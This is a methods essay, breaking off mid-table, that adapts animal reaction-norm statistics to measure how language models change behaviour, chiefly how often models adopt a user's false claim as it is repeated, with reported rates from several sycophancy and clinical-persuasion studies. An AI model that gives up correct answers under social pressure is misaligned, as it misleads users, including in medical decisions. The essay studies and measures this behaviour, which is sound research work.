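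Studies differ on whether more aggressive animals are also more plastic. Ural owl mothers that defend their nests more aggressively also change their aggressiveness more, but Kermany cites an experiment in which it was the less aggressive mice that adjusted to their social context. Goold and Newberry describe a study of tree swallows by Betini and Norris in which aggressive males changed their nest defense more with temperature, but females showed no such relation. Plasticity benefited only the nonaggressive males.

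Level and scatter were uncorrelated in the dogs (0.00, interval −0.10 to 0.10), but their correlation was 0.92 in the mice, so more active mice were much less predictable. The mouse correlation could partly reflect the units, since distances moved usually vary more when they are larger. Dogs with more scatter also changed more over their stay. Goold and Newberry suggest that a more responsive animal may also react to small disturbances, which would increase its scatter.

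### Explanations for differences in slope

*Recent models for adaptive personality differences* (Dingemanse and Wolf, 2010) reviews explanations of why evolution would produce individuals that behave differently. Several models start from differences in state, meaning features such as size, energy reserves or health that change how much an action helps or harms the animal. In one model, animals receive an imperfect cue that a predator is near and must either keep foraging or run. Large animals, which are hard to eat, always forage, and small ones always run. Only medium-sized animals use the cue, running when it is present and foraging when it is absent.

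This model predicts a pattern that the usual analysis would miss. If foraging is coded as 1 and not foraging as 0, and the two cue conditions are coded as −0.5 and 0.5, large animals have an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0, small ones an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0, and intermediate ones an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of −1. With equal numbers of large and small animals, intercept and slope are uncorrelated, even though an animal's intercept determines whether it responds to the cue. To find this pattern, researchers would have to plot slope against intercept.

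A second explanation depends on experience. Responding to conditions takes time and other resources, partly because the animal has to find out what the conditions are. If an animal that has responded before can do so more easily or with more benefit, small initial differences will grow and persist. Individuals should then keep their slopes, which the modest repeatabilities support only weakly. Slopes should also diverge with experience, but comparing older and younger animals at a single time is a poor test of that. Older dogs had steeper slopes on average, but this doesn't show whether they differed more from each other than younger dogs did.

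The follow-up sparrow study is the most direct test here of competing explanations for slope differences. The first is that a second environmental variable causes them. In the 2011 study, visits rose more steeply with brood size when nestlings were older, so a parent with a large brood would seem especially responsive to nestling age. The second is that parents differ in quality or condition, and the third is that they differ in how well they update their information about what the nestlings need.

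Brood size was the only additional environmental variable that mattered, which gives the first hypothesis some support. There was little sign of differences in quality. The study then enlarged or reduced broods for two hours at two nestling ages. Parents that are better at tracking demand should respond strongly both to the sudden change and to the slow growth of their nestlings, but the correlations between the two responses did not fit any of the three hypotheses. There may be several causes, or parents may use information that none of the hypotheses includes.

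Other evidence for the condition hypothesis concerns average behavior more than plasticity. Wetzel found that parents hatched from larger eggs fed their own young more often, and that parents with more genetic diversity were more likely to bring large food items. Skill at solving a foraging problem did not predict parental care. In 42 females, genetic diversity also predicted clutch and egg size but not plasticity, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate link with plasticity.

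If condition or skill at gathering information made an animal plastic in general, individuals that responded strongly in one way should also respond strongly in others. The cunner results do not support this, since the fish differed greatly in metabolic response but little or not at all in behavioral response. In the birdsong study, the slope of one song measure over successive songs correlated at −0.69 (interval −0.97 to −0.29) with that measure's slope over singing position. The two responses are therefore linked, which a separate analysis of each gradient would have missed. Because the slopes are signed, the negative correlation does not show that birds plastic in one respect were rigid in the other.

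## Setting up the same measurement for a language model

Most of the design for animals carries over to language models. Parts of it are easier, because the researcher writes every prompt and a model can't choose conditions that suit it. Each conversation also starts fresh if memory features are off, so habituation between tests is not a concern. But the behavior of interest is often yes or no, such as whether the model accepts a false claim.

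### The individual and the behavior

The individual is one fixed set of weights (the numbers that training leaves inside a model) with one fixed system prompt. Researchers could define the individual differently, since O'Dea and colleagues note that the grouping variable in a mixed model can also be a family or a population. The system prompt is part of the individual because instructions can change how strongly a model responds to the gradient. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), telling models to consider the credibility of sources weakened their bias toward repeated information, though usually not enough to remove it.

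Other settings must also stay fixed. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked models 200 questions and then had a scripted user push a particular answer for three turns. On hard logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5 ended up adopting the user's wrong answer in 19.2% of conversations with reasoning switched off and in none with reasoning at its maximum. Researchers should therefore treat the same model with and without reasoning as two individuals. They should also record the exact dated version, since companies sometimes replace a model without changing its name.

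The behavior in the examples below is agreement with a false claim. The claim must be one that a model could resist but might accept. Yang and colleagues' eight models, all with reasoning off, gave up well-known facts in only 1.3% of conversations, which leaves almost no variation for a slope to describe. They gave in on 29.7% of the hard puzzles, but mostly on puzzles they couldn't solve, where the rate was 35.5%, compared with 3.5% on puzzles they solved reliably. A researcher who used only hard puzzles would be measuring ability as much as deference. To avoid both problems, a researcher can ask each question several times without pressure, keep the questions that every model usually gets right, and run a pilot to find false claims that some models sometimes accept.

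### A graded prompt variable

The gradient must be a quantity in the prompt that the experimenter can vary in steps of known size. Here x is the number of times the user repeats the false claim after first stating it, so the user has stated it once at x = 0 and five times at x = 4.

A gradient can easily change two things at once. Yang and colleagues made the user's wording more direct with each turn, and *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) also sent models four escalating messages, so later messages differ from earlier ones in content as well as in how many came before them. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, avoided this by sending GPT-4o the same message ten times in a row after it had diagnosed a case correctly. In another experiment, they told models that a physician had been right in 0, 3, 6 or 9 of nine previous cases and that the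 model had been right in the rest. A model that follows the physician more as the physician's record improves may therefore be responding to the physician's successes, its own failures or both.

Some prompt variables have an order but no unit. Zhu and colleagues attributed the same diagnosis to a medical student, a resident, an attending physician or a specialist, but the step from student to resident isn't necessarily as large as the step from attending physician to specialist. Other variables, such as the physician's country or the wording of a claim, have no order, so responses to them have no slope. A researcher can still treat each country or wording as a separate condition and estimate correlations between them, as in the character-state model.

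The rate at which a model adopts the user's answer may not rise in a straight line as the user repeats a claim. Among conversations that ended with the model adopting the user's answer, Yang and colleagues found that the model first did so right after the first push in 84% of cases, after the second in 9% and after the third in 7%. A line that starts before the user makes the claim would have to fit a large jump followed by small steps. Starting at the first statement of the claim avoids the jump, and a separate condition with no claim then measures how often the model gives the false answer unprompted. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, however, GPT-4o first changed its diagnosis between the fourth and sixth message on average. Researchers should therefore look at the raw rates for each model before fitting lines.

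### Three kinds of prompt sensitivity

People use "prompt sensitivity" for three different things:

| Name | What changes between two outputs | Nearest counterpart in animals |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | The graded variable, for example four repetitions instead of none | Plasticity |
| Wording scatter | The phrasing, while the meaning and x stay the same | Scatter from conditions that should not matter |
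| Sampling scatter | Nothing, because the researcher runs the same prompt again | None that a researcher can isolate |

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), which varied the language of moral stories, points out that a model can change many of its verdicts without becoming more lenient or harsher overall. That model would appear highly sensitive if we counted how often its answers flip, although its average response to the change in language is about zero.

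Wordings are equivalent only if they give the model the same information. Adding a reason changes the information and can greatly change the response. GPT-4o switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 1.2% of cases when a clinician only asserted the wrong answer, but in 31.2% when the assertion came with a plausible, fabricated argument. "I'm sure it's X" and "I'm certain the answer is X" are more likely to be equivalent. If one wording raises agreement in nearly every model, it is probably more forceful than the others.

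A model that responds to x may not be deferring to the user, since any new information in the prompt might sway it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore attributes the same wrong claim either to the user or to another source. Running the whole gradient in both versions would show whether a model's slope depends on who makes the claim.

### A model for a yes-or-no behavior

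A straight line describes a probability poorly, because it eventually goes below 0 or above 1. The usual solution is to draw the line on the log-odds scale. If p is the probability that the model agrees with the claim, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of +1, and 5% has log-odds of about −3. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

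The conclusion can depend on whether switching is measured in percentage points or log-odds. As the physician's stated record rose from 0 to 3, 6 and 9 correct cases, GPT-4o switched to the physician's answer in 0.8%, 2.4%, 5.8% and 18.8% of the cases in which the two disagreed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a perfect record is especially persuasive, since the last step is much the largest in percentage points. In log-odds, the three steps are 1.1, 0.9 and 1.3, so GPT-4o's responses are close to a straight line. For Claude Sonnet 5, the steps in log-odds are 0.3, 0.5 and 1.3, so the jump at a perfect record remains.

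For one model and one wording, the full equation is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (b₀ + I) + (b₁ + S)x + w + d

The first two terms are the same as in the random-slope model for animals, except that I and S now belong to a language model. *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Mixed-Effects Logistic Regression* (2026) gives the standard form of such a model for yes-or-no outcomes. The term w is the effect of a wording on all models alike, and d is the extra effect of that wording on this particular model. Each model has its own variance of d, written V_d, which follows an equation like the one for an animal's residual variance:

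ln(V_d) = v₀ + P

A model with a high P is one whose agreement depends heavily on the exact phrasing, so it has low predictability.

The term d is easy to leave out, and its variance then goes into the residual. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits separate effects for the brand, language, provider and prompt but no combinations of them, so it cautions that the residual contains those combinations as well as noise between repeats. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) asked ten models to rate words on scales such as concreteness and morality, five times each. Their equation does include the combination, with one effect for the word, one for the model, one for that model's response to that word, and a residual. The equation above has the same structure, with wordings in place of words and a slope added.

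### Two invented models

Suppose model A has log-odds of −3 + x and model B has log-odds of −1.5 + 0.25x, averaged over wordings. Each repetition multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7 for A and by 1.3 for B. Converting back to probabilities gives:

| Repetitions (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A agrees | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Model B agrees | 18% | 22% | 27% | 32% | 38% |

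B is more than three times as likely as A to agree if a user states the false claim once and then drops it, but A is about twice as likely as B to agree if the user keeps insisting. Averaged over all five levels, A agrees in 33% of cases and B in 27%. A would therefore appear more sycophantic on a benchmark that reported one overall score, while B would appear more sycophantic on a benchmark with a single push.

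A's outputs change a lot with repetition, but someone who knows how many times the user repeated the claim can predict the changes. The table doesn't include scatter from wording. Suppose model C has the same line as A, but the phrasing also shifts its log-odds with a standard deviation of 1.5. At x = 0, one phrasing might give 1% agreement and another 18%, and someone who knows only the number of repetitions can't tell which to expect.

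Wording scatter can also bias the slope. If a researcher pools all of C's outputs without recording the wording, C's agreement averages about 10% at x = 0 and 67% at x = 4, compared with 5% and 73% for A. Scatter pulls the average probability toward 50%, because a model at 5% can rise a lot but fall only a little. A line fitted to the pooled rates would have a slope of about 0.74, so C would look less responsive to repetition than A, although both have a true slope of 1. Including the term d prevents this bias if the researcher records the wordings.

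### Why predictability must be read across wordings

If an output is coded 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise, the variance among repeated samples of one prompt is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.05 at p = 5%. Two models that agree with the same prompt 30% of the time must therefore have the same sampling variance, whereas two birds that average 10 attacks can vary by very different amounts. Because sampling variance gives no information beyond p, Model A would look nearly six times as erratic at x = 3 as at x = 0 simply because its probability is closer to 50%.

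Differences in predictability show up only when the researcher compares wordings. Suppose that, at a given x, two models each agree in 30% of cases on average over 20 wordings. The first agrees with a probability of 30% for every wording. The second always agrees with six of the wordings and never with the other fourteen. The total variance of the outputs is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both models, but it is all sampling scatter in the first and all wording scatter in the second.

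With one sample per wording, each model would agree about six times out of twenty on average, so the results would not distinguish them. With ten samples per wording, the second model would give ten identical answers to each wording, while the first would usually give a mixture. So researchers need many wordings to measure wording scatter, and repeated samples of each wording to separate it from sampling scatter.

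Yang and colleagues wrote most of their pressure phrases in three versions, which prevents any single phrasing from driving the averages. But each question used the same version throughout, so comparing versions also means comparing different questions, and we can't tell from the results how much a model's answer depends on phrasing.

### Sampling temperature

A researcher can make a language model's responses nearly deterministic by lowering the sampling temperature, a setting that has no equivalent in animals. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the scatter among sampled responses as a fixed trait of the model.

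Temperature also changes the intercept and slope. When a model answers with a single word, yes or no, the program divides the log-odds by the temperature before it picks one. If the lines for A and B were measured at a temperature of 1, they become −6 + 2x and −3 + 0.5x at a temperature of 0.5. Both slopes double, even though the weights and prompts are the same. The lines still cross at x = 2, but the rate of agreement there falls from 27% to 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, each model's rate of agreement turns into a step. A never agrees when there are fewer than three repetitions and always agrees when there are more than three, while B doesn't agree at any x up to 4. The relation is less exact for longer answers, because the program makes many choices in producing each one.

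Researchers therefore need to use the same temperature for every model and report it. Otherwise, the slopes are effectively in different units, as if one were measured in attacks per box and another in attacks per pair of boxes.

A temperature of zero isn't a good default for this measurement. It makes repeated samples nearly identical, which hides how close a model is to changing its answer, and it doesn't remove the scatter that comes from wording. In *Personality at Scale*, Tosato, Lemay and colleagues gave models a personality questionnaire 100 times at a temperature of zero, shuffling the questions each time, and the scores still varied. Kriegmair and Wulff collected word ratings both deterministically and with random sampling. They conclude that the deterministic ratings are easier to replicate but lose the variance structure. The deterministic ratings were also further from human ratings.

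### A feasible design

A reasonable design has 20 models, 5 levels of repetition (x = 0 to 4), 20 wordings and 10 samples of each combination. This gives 20 × 5 × 20 × 10 = 20,000 outputs for one false claim, or 1,000 per model. Each model is tested with every wording at every level, so the analysis can separate w, d and the slope. The study would be modest by current standards, since Yang and colleagues collected almost 104,000 replies.

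One way to collect the outputs is to hold 4,000 conversations and record the model's answer after each of the five statements of the claim. This takes only 20,000 replies, but a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. In Yang and colleagues' data, a model that resisted the first push usually resisted the others. Five answers from one conversation therefore contain much less information than five independent ones, and the analysis needs an extra term for the conversation. The other way is to run a separate conversation for each level and score only the final answer. The outputs are then independent, but the models have to write 60,000 replies to produce the 20,000 that are scored.

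With separate conversations, the standard error of a single model's slope would be small, about 0.07 for A and 0.05 for B, compared with a difference of 0.75 between their slopes. Each wording's effect on each model is estimated from 50 outputs, which gives an error variance of about 0.1 on the log-odds scale. The equation assumes that a wording shifts the log-odds equally at every x, which researchers can check by plotting each wording's rates along the gradient.

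The number of models is the main constraint, so taking more samples per prompt would not help much. Going by the guidelines for animal studies from van de Pol and from Mitchell and colleagues, twenty models are about enough to estimate the variances in intercept and slope, but too few to estimate the intercept–slope correlation or differences in predictability well. Twenty wordings per model give roughly the same precision as twenty tests per animal, which is enough to detect large differences in scatter.

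Several smaller decisions affect the quality of the data:

- If the model chooses between listed answers, the order of the options can matter. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) calculates its log-odds contrasts separately for each answer order and then averages them. It also uses two baselines, one with a neutral message from the user and one with no message, because receiving another message could itself change the answer.
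- Someone has to decide whether each reply agrees with the claim. Yang and colleagues used two language models as judges, which gave the same label to at least 95.7% of the replies in every configuration. On a sample of 120 replies where the judges agreed, the majority of three human annotators agreed with them on 118.
- A single claim gives slopes for that claim only. Five claims would take 100,000 outputs, and the model would need intercepts and slopes that vary by claim as well.

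### A precedent from word order

Researchers already use random slopes to study language models. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, studied why models often give the same answer after someone scrambles the words of a sentence. They argue that other clues often make the order redundant. Anyone can restore a scrambled "Sam throws the rock", since rocks don't throw, but a scrambled "Sam beats John" could equally have been "John beats Sam".

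They measured redundancy by training a model to restore scrambled sentences. For each sentence, they divided the probability of the original sentence given its scrambled words by its probability without them, then took the logarithm. A high score means that the original order is easy to infer from the scrambled words. This score was the gradient. The behavior was whether RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, gave the same label to the scrambled and the original sentence. They included only sentences that RoBERTa had labeled correctly in their original order.

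The individuals were seven tasks, such as judging film reviews or answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Chen and colleagues interpret each task's intercept as its difficulty and its slope as its sensitivity to word order. The lines for film reviews and for one of the two tasks on sentence similarity were almost flat. The steepest lines were for the questions about passages and for a task on choosing the more plausible alternative.

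The analysis shows that the approach works on the log-odds scale, but it supports only modest conclusions. The average slope was 1.87, with an interval from −0.09 to 3.67 that includes zero, although Chen and colleagues describe the effect as significant. Seven tasks are too few to estimate reliably how much slopes vary. The tasks also covered different ranges of the gradient, so a curved response could look like a difference in slope.

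"Sensitivity to word order" is also a misleading name for the slope. A task that scrambling never affected would have a flat, high line, and a task where scrambling always reduced the model to guessing, however recoverable the order was, would have a flat, low one. Both slopes would be zero, although the second task is as sensitive to word order as a task can be. The slope measures how much the damage from scrambling depends on redundancy, and we also need the intercept to tell how much damage there is.

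Because the study used one model, it describes differences among tasks, not among models. A study that gave several models the same sentences could estimate a slope for each model. The result also may not apply to current models. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models given written reasoning with its words shuffled still reached 62% to 90% accuracy on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

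### Few models, many of them related

A mixed model treats individuals as independent draws from a population, but language models often come in families that share training data and methods, much as siblings share genes. The 60 models in *Conduct Under Pressure* come from only 13 companies. Kriegmair and Wulff's ten models come from eight providers and include two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.

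Suppose a researcher tests four models from each of five companies, and the slopes of models from the same company correlate at 0.8. The 20 models then give about as much information on the average slope as six unrelated ones. The researcher could test one model per company, as Yang and colleagues did with eight models from eight developers, but this makes the sample smaller. The researcher could instead add an intercept and slope for each company, as an analysis of animals can include a family effect. Adding these company effects also shows whether slopes differ more between companies than within them, though the estimate will be imprecise with few companies.

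Models can also become unavailable. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) revisits a 2023 finding that a model rated statements as more true after they were repeated, partly because the original study used a single model that is now deprecated. If a study includes models with downloadable weights, researchers can repeat at least part of it later.

### Models that never give in

Some models will probably never agree with the claim, and then the data can't determine their slope. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), ten of thirteen models had no successes on a yes-or-no outcome, so the effect of the experimental condition on their odds could not be identified. A similar problem arises if a model agrees a few times at x = 4 and never at any lower x. A steeper line always fits such data better, so no finite slope is best. Statisticians call this problem separation. *Correction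 or Manipulation?* (2026) estimates a slope for how often each model concedes as the pressure increases, and flags several of these slopes for separation.

The random-slope model returns a finite slope for a language model with no or almost no agreements, but the estimate comes largely from the other models' data, as it did for the friendliest shelter dogs. Researchers should report which language models this applies to, and choose claims or a range of x that raise most models' agreement rates clearly above zero.

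### Questionnaires in place of behavior

A questionnaire gives a score for each trait based on how the model describes itself. Tosato and colleagues used the Big Five Inventory, in which the model rates its agreement with 44 statements from 1 to 5. Such a score can serve as y in all the equations above, but its slope along a gradient would describe changes in the model's self-description, which may differ from changes in its behavior. For example, a model could give itself the highest score for standing by its opinions and still agree with the false claim after two repetitions. Kriegmair and Wulff consider these inventories ill-suited to language models because their designers intended them for human self-report and their validity does not transfer.

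Biologists cannot give animals a questionnaire, so they count behaviors such as attacks. The equivalent for a language model is to put it in the situation and record what it does. A researcher who also wants to use a questionnaire can fit the two-trait version of the random-slope model, which estimates how strongly the questionnaire's intercepts and slopes correlate with those of the behavior. This takes at least as many language models as estimating the correlation between a single behavior's intercept and slope.

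## What existing measurements of language models show about level, slope and scatter

The largest comparisons of language models were not designed to estimate reaction norms, but their data contain some information about slope and scatter. Most report one average per behavior for each model, and they use words such as "trait" and "bias" in their own ways.

### Levels in records of real tasks

The biggest collection comes from agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and call tools such as a command line or a web browser. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) gathered 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks. Each trajectory records what an agent wrote and did in one attempt at one task. They discarded unsuitable trajectories and kept at most 30 for each combination of model, type of task and harness (the program that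 carries out the model's commands and returns the results), which left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models, 12 types of task and 50 harnesses.

They described every trajectory with 318 features. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled each step with behaviors such as planning, reasoning or retrieving information, and 211 of the features record how often each behavior occurs, what follows it and when in the run it happens. The other 107 come from LIWC-22, a program that calculates what percentage of a text's words belong to categories such as politeness or certainty.

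For each feature, they fitted this equation to the individual trajectories:

feature = average + task effect + harness effect + γ + e

Here γ is the model's own deviation, which Zhao and colleagues call a per-model random intercept. It plays the same role as I in the random-slope model. Without γ, if one model produced most of the runs in some harness, that model's habits would be counted as an effect of the harness. The task and harness effects are the same for all 80 models, however, as in a model of birds in which every bird responds to density in the same way.

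Zhao and colleagues then subtracted the estimated task and harness effects and put the features through three filters:

| Filter | What it measures | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Agreement between two random halves of a model's runs on one type of task | 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistency | Average correlation, across models, between one type of task and another | 0.3 | 118 |
| Discriminability | Share of the remaining variance that lies among models | 0.10 | 79 |

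Stability is the correlation r between the two sets of half-averages, corrected for the halved sample with the formula 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.54 gives a stability of about 0.70, which is just enough. Discriminability is adjusted repeatability, which leaves out the variance due to task and harness.

Among the 79 surviving features, the median repeatability is 0.16 for actions and 0.21 for word use, compared with the average of 0.37 that Bell and colleagues found in animals. The use of "we" has the highest repeatability, 0.49. One run is therefore a weak guide to how a model usually works, but at a repeatability of 0.16, the average of ten runs has a reliability of about 0.66.

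GPT-OSS-120B's action labels are a weak point. On 56 steps that a person also labeled, agreement between the two, corrected for chance, was 0.30 overall, where 1 is perfect, and only 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. Random mistakes would only add scatter, but if GPT-OSS-120B tends to misread one model's writing style as planning, that mistake will recur in every run and pass all three filters as a stable difference between models.

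The 80 models are also not independent individuals, because part of the variation among them is variation among companies. Zhao and colleagues condensed the surviving features into six dimensions with factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together across models. One dimension, "planful", describes models that keep stating what they will do next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 score among the highest on it and GPT-5.1 scores the lowest, and 15 of the 18 OpenAI models are below average.

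### Features on which models change places

The consistency filter averages a feature's cross-environment correlation over pairs of task types and removes features on which the models change rank from one type of task to another. Zhao and colleagues want behavior that belongs to the model whatever the task, so they treat a feature that separates models only on some tasks as a spurious trait. In reaction-norm terms, however, stable changes of rank are individual-by-environment interactions. The filter therefore discards the features on which models differ most clearly in how they respond to the task.

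The filter removed 61 features that had already passed the stability test. A rough calculation indicates how large the interactions between model and task must be for these features. It uses each model's average on each type of task, after removing the task effects that all models share. A stability of 0.7 or more means that at least 70% of the variance among these averages is reproducible. A consistency below 0.3 means that less than 30% of the variance comes from differences among models that carry over to other tasks. The rest of the reproducible variance, at least 40% of the total, must come from how particular models behave on particular tasks. The calculation treats all task types as equally variable, and some of this remainder may reflect the harness or the benchmark instead of the task. Even so, for these 61 features, the interaction is larger than the lasting difference in level.

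Many of the retained features also have sizable interactions. Words that LIWC-22 associates with power have a stability of 0.98 but a consistency of 0.33. At that correlation, under the same assumptions as in the animal examples, 39% of pairs of models change order between two types of task. Words about affiliation are the most consistent feature, at 0.73, and 24% of pairs still change order.

Types of task have no natural order, so these results cannot provide a slope. Position within a run does have an order, and ten of the features come close to measuring a response to it. Each is the share of one behavior in the last third of a run minus its share in the first third. None of the ten is among the 79 surviving features, although nine features that measure the amount of a behavior in a single third are. The models may change in much the same way as a run goes on, or their changes may not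 carry over from task to task. The difference scores may also be too imprecise, because each contains the noise of both its parts.

### The same interaction as "individuality"

Kriegmair and Wulff treat the interaction as the thing to measure. Their word-rating study produced 74.9 million ratings of more than 100,000 words on 14 scales. The four terms of their equation have close counterparts in a reaction-norm analysis, although they do not make the comparison themselves:

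| Kriegmair and Wulff's term | What it means | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | The part of a word's rating that all models share | The population's average response |
| Bias | A model's tendency to rate every word higher or lower | Intercept |
| Idiosyncrasy | A model's departure on one word from what trait and bias predict | Differences in responsiveness, with words as environments |
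| Residual | Differences between repeats of the same prompt | Sampling scatter |

"Trait" here means what the models have in common, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in personality research. On average, trait accounts for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, while bias and residual together account for the other 51%. Idiosyncrasy ranges from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. To check whether noise could produce these figures, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated ratings with no interaction and analyzed them in the same way. The estimated interaction was below 0.033% on every scale.

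They conclude that models have an individuality that response biases cannot explain. Their equation removes only one kind of response bias, though, which is a constant shift. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the shared ratings of four words on a scale from feminine (1) to masculine (7) are 2, 3, 5 and 6:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Bias | Idiosyncrasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
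| Shared rating | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Model A | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | +1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 0 | −1, −0.5, +0.5, +1 |
| Model C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0, +2, −2, 0 |

Model A rates everything one point higher. Model C disagrees with the others about two of the words. Model B agrees with the others about every word but gives more extreme ratings, which lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.5 when plotted against the shared ratings. The equation counts both C's disagreement and B's exaggeration as idiosyncrasy. Giving each model its own slope on the shared rating would separate B's difference in slope from C's disagreement.

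A further test by Kriegmair and Wulff suggests that exaggeration does not explain all of the idiosyncrasy. They predicted each model's idiosyncrasies on one scale from its idiosyncrasies on the other 13, then repeated this using the other models' idiosyncrasies as predictors. A model's own idiosyncrasies explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance. If all models were like B, their idiosyncrasies would all be proportional to the shared ratings, so other models' idiosyncrasies would predict a model's as well as its own did. At least some of the idiosyncrasy is therefore like C's, but the test does not measure how much of the 16.9% is.

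Each scale also had only one prompt, so a model's bias is its level under that wording, and another wording might move some models more than others. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the idiosyncrasies persist when the words appear in context, and whether they predict any other behavior.

### What models report and what they do

Zhao and colleagues also compared the six dimensions with scores from a Big Five questionnaire, in which the models describe themselves. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute size, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Four of the dimensions were matched to the questionnaire trait closest in meaning. For example, "planful" correlated at 0.12 with conscientiousness, and "energetic" at 0.07 with extraversion. The largest correlation in size among the matched pairs was −0.20, between "responsible" and agreeableness, which is in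 the wrong direction. In people, self-reported traits correlate at around 0.30 with matching behavior.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowledge and action, as did earlier studies that used purpose-built scenarios. Any one pair is weak evidence. The published P values imply that about 65 models had questionnaire scores, so the 95% interval for the correlation between "energetic" and extraversion runs from about −0.18 to 0.31, which just includes the human figure. The four matched pairs together are stronger evidence, because their correlations average 0.03 at most.

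The dimension names may exaggerate the gap between questionnaire scores and behavior. Models score high on "energetic" when they narrate their own checking ("let me check") and add positive interjections, and high on "responsible" when they write "we", "you" and "please". A model could accurately describe itself as sociable and still write terse notes while it repairs software. The low correlations show that a questionnaire score can't replace a measurement of how a model writes and plans while working, but they don't show that the questionnaire fails to predict behavior in general.

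Reaction norms offer another reason to expect low correlations, one that Zhao and colleagues do not discuss. The questionnaire describes a model in one setting, with one kind of prompt, while the behavior scores are averages over many tasks and exclude features on which models change rank. If a model's self-description changes with its situation, its questionnaire score need not match its average in other settings.

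### Self-descriptions that move with the situation

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, measured how far Big Five scores shift between situations. They gave a 60-item questionnaire to four models and two agent systems, first in a neutral setting and then after telling them that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or going through one of six life events, such as marriage or divorce. This produced 39,240 records. Each shift is the score in a situation minus the neutral score, so it is a contrast between two conditions, not a slope along a gradient.

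Only some of the results are usable. In the table of life-event effects, the values for Claude Sonnet 4 across all six events equal the published human values multiplied by a fixed number for each trait, such as 1.3 for openness. The values for GPT-OSS-120B follow the same pattern with other multipliers. Real measurements would almost never line up like this. The text also contradicts the tabulated values. It describes a large fall in Claude's conscientiousness after divorce, where the table has a small rise. In the results for places, it describes Gemini 2.0 Flash as becoming more extraverted in several places, but all the model's coefficients in the table are negative.

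For life events, that leaves two models whose tables and text broadly agree. These are their standardized changes, meaning the shift divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

| Event | Extraversion, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Extraversion, GPT-4o-mini | Neuroticism, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Neuroticism, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | −18.5 | −1.7 | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| Job loss | −13.0 | −1.5 | +2.5 | +1.8 |
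| Childbirth | −2.4 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Graduation | +0.8 | +0.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| Marriage | +1.7 | +0.7 | −2.5 | +0.1 |
| New relationship | +3.5 | +0.7 | −4.2 | +0.2 |

Both models' self-reported extraversion falls and neuroticism rises after a divorce or the loss of a job. Gemini seems far more responsive, but we can't be sure because the changes are standardized. If two models both drop by 10 points, and their scores have standard deviations of 5 and 0.5, their standardized changes are −2 and −20, so the more predictable model looks ten times as plastic. Gemini's repeated scores varied less than GPT-4o-mini's, so some of the contrast in the table probably comes from scatter. Comparing slopes requires the shifts in raw points. For GPT-4o-mini after divorce, these were −10.3 for extraversion and +11.6 for neuroticism, on scales with a maximum of 60.

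The prompts also make the shifts hard to interpret. They contained an instruction to become immersed in the situation, a note that it might influence the model's reactions, and the scores and some of the answers from the neutral test. A large shift may therefore come from a model that follows instructions well, and a small one from a model that stays close to the earlier answers in the prompt.

The agent systems provide some evidence that a model's weights alone do not determine its response. In this study, AutoGen, a program for building agents, ran on GPT-4o-mini, and its conscientiousness score dropped by 16 to 18 points after job loss and graduation. Without AutoGen, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness hardly changed after graduation (+0.18 standard deviations, interval −0.57 to 0.93). A researcher comparing reaction norms would have to count GPT-4o-mini with and without AutoGen as two individuals,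 as with a change of system prompt.

### Scatter, and a score that mixes it with responsiveness

One published index looks like a measure of plasticity. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, profiled ten small models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, on four dimensions of "temperament". The first, Reactivity, is how much a model's output varies when the circumstances change but the task does not. Jeong changed the circumstances in four ways:

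- rephrasing the question without changing its meaning
- changing the setting, for example from a hospital to a boardroom
- describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss
- adding or removing an observer

The sampling temperature was zero, which removes most sampling scatter. Jeong scored how much the outputs differed within each matched pair of prompts and averaged the differences. A higher average means a more reactive model.

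Jeong states that the score captures the size of the sensitivity and not its direction, so Reactivity is not a signed slope. It isn't a clean measure of scatter either, because it combines rewordings, which should not matter, with changes of setting and audience, which might. Suppose that each output is a number, and that three invented models answer four questions with and without an observer, and again in a second wording:

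| | Change when an observer is present | Change when reworded | Average signed response to the observer | Mean size of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
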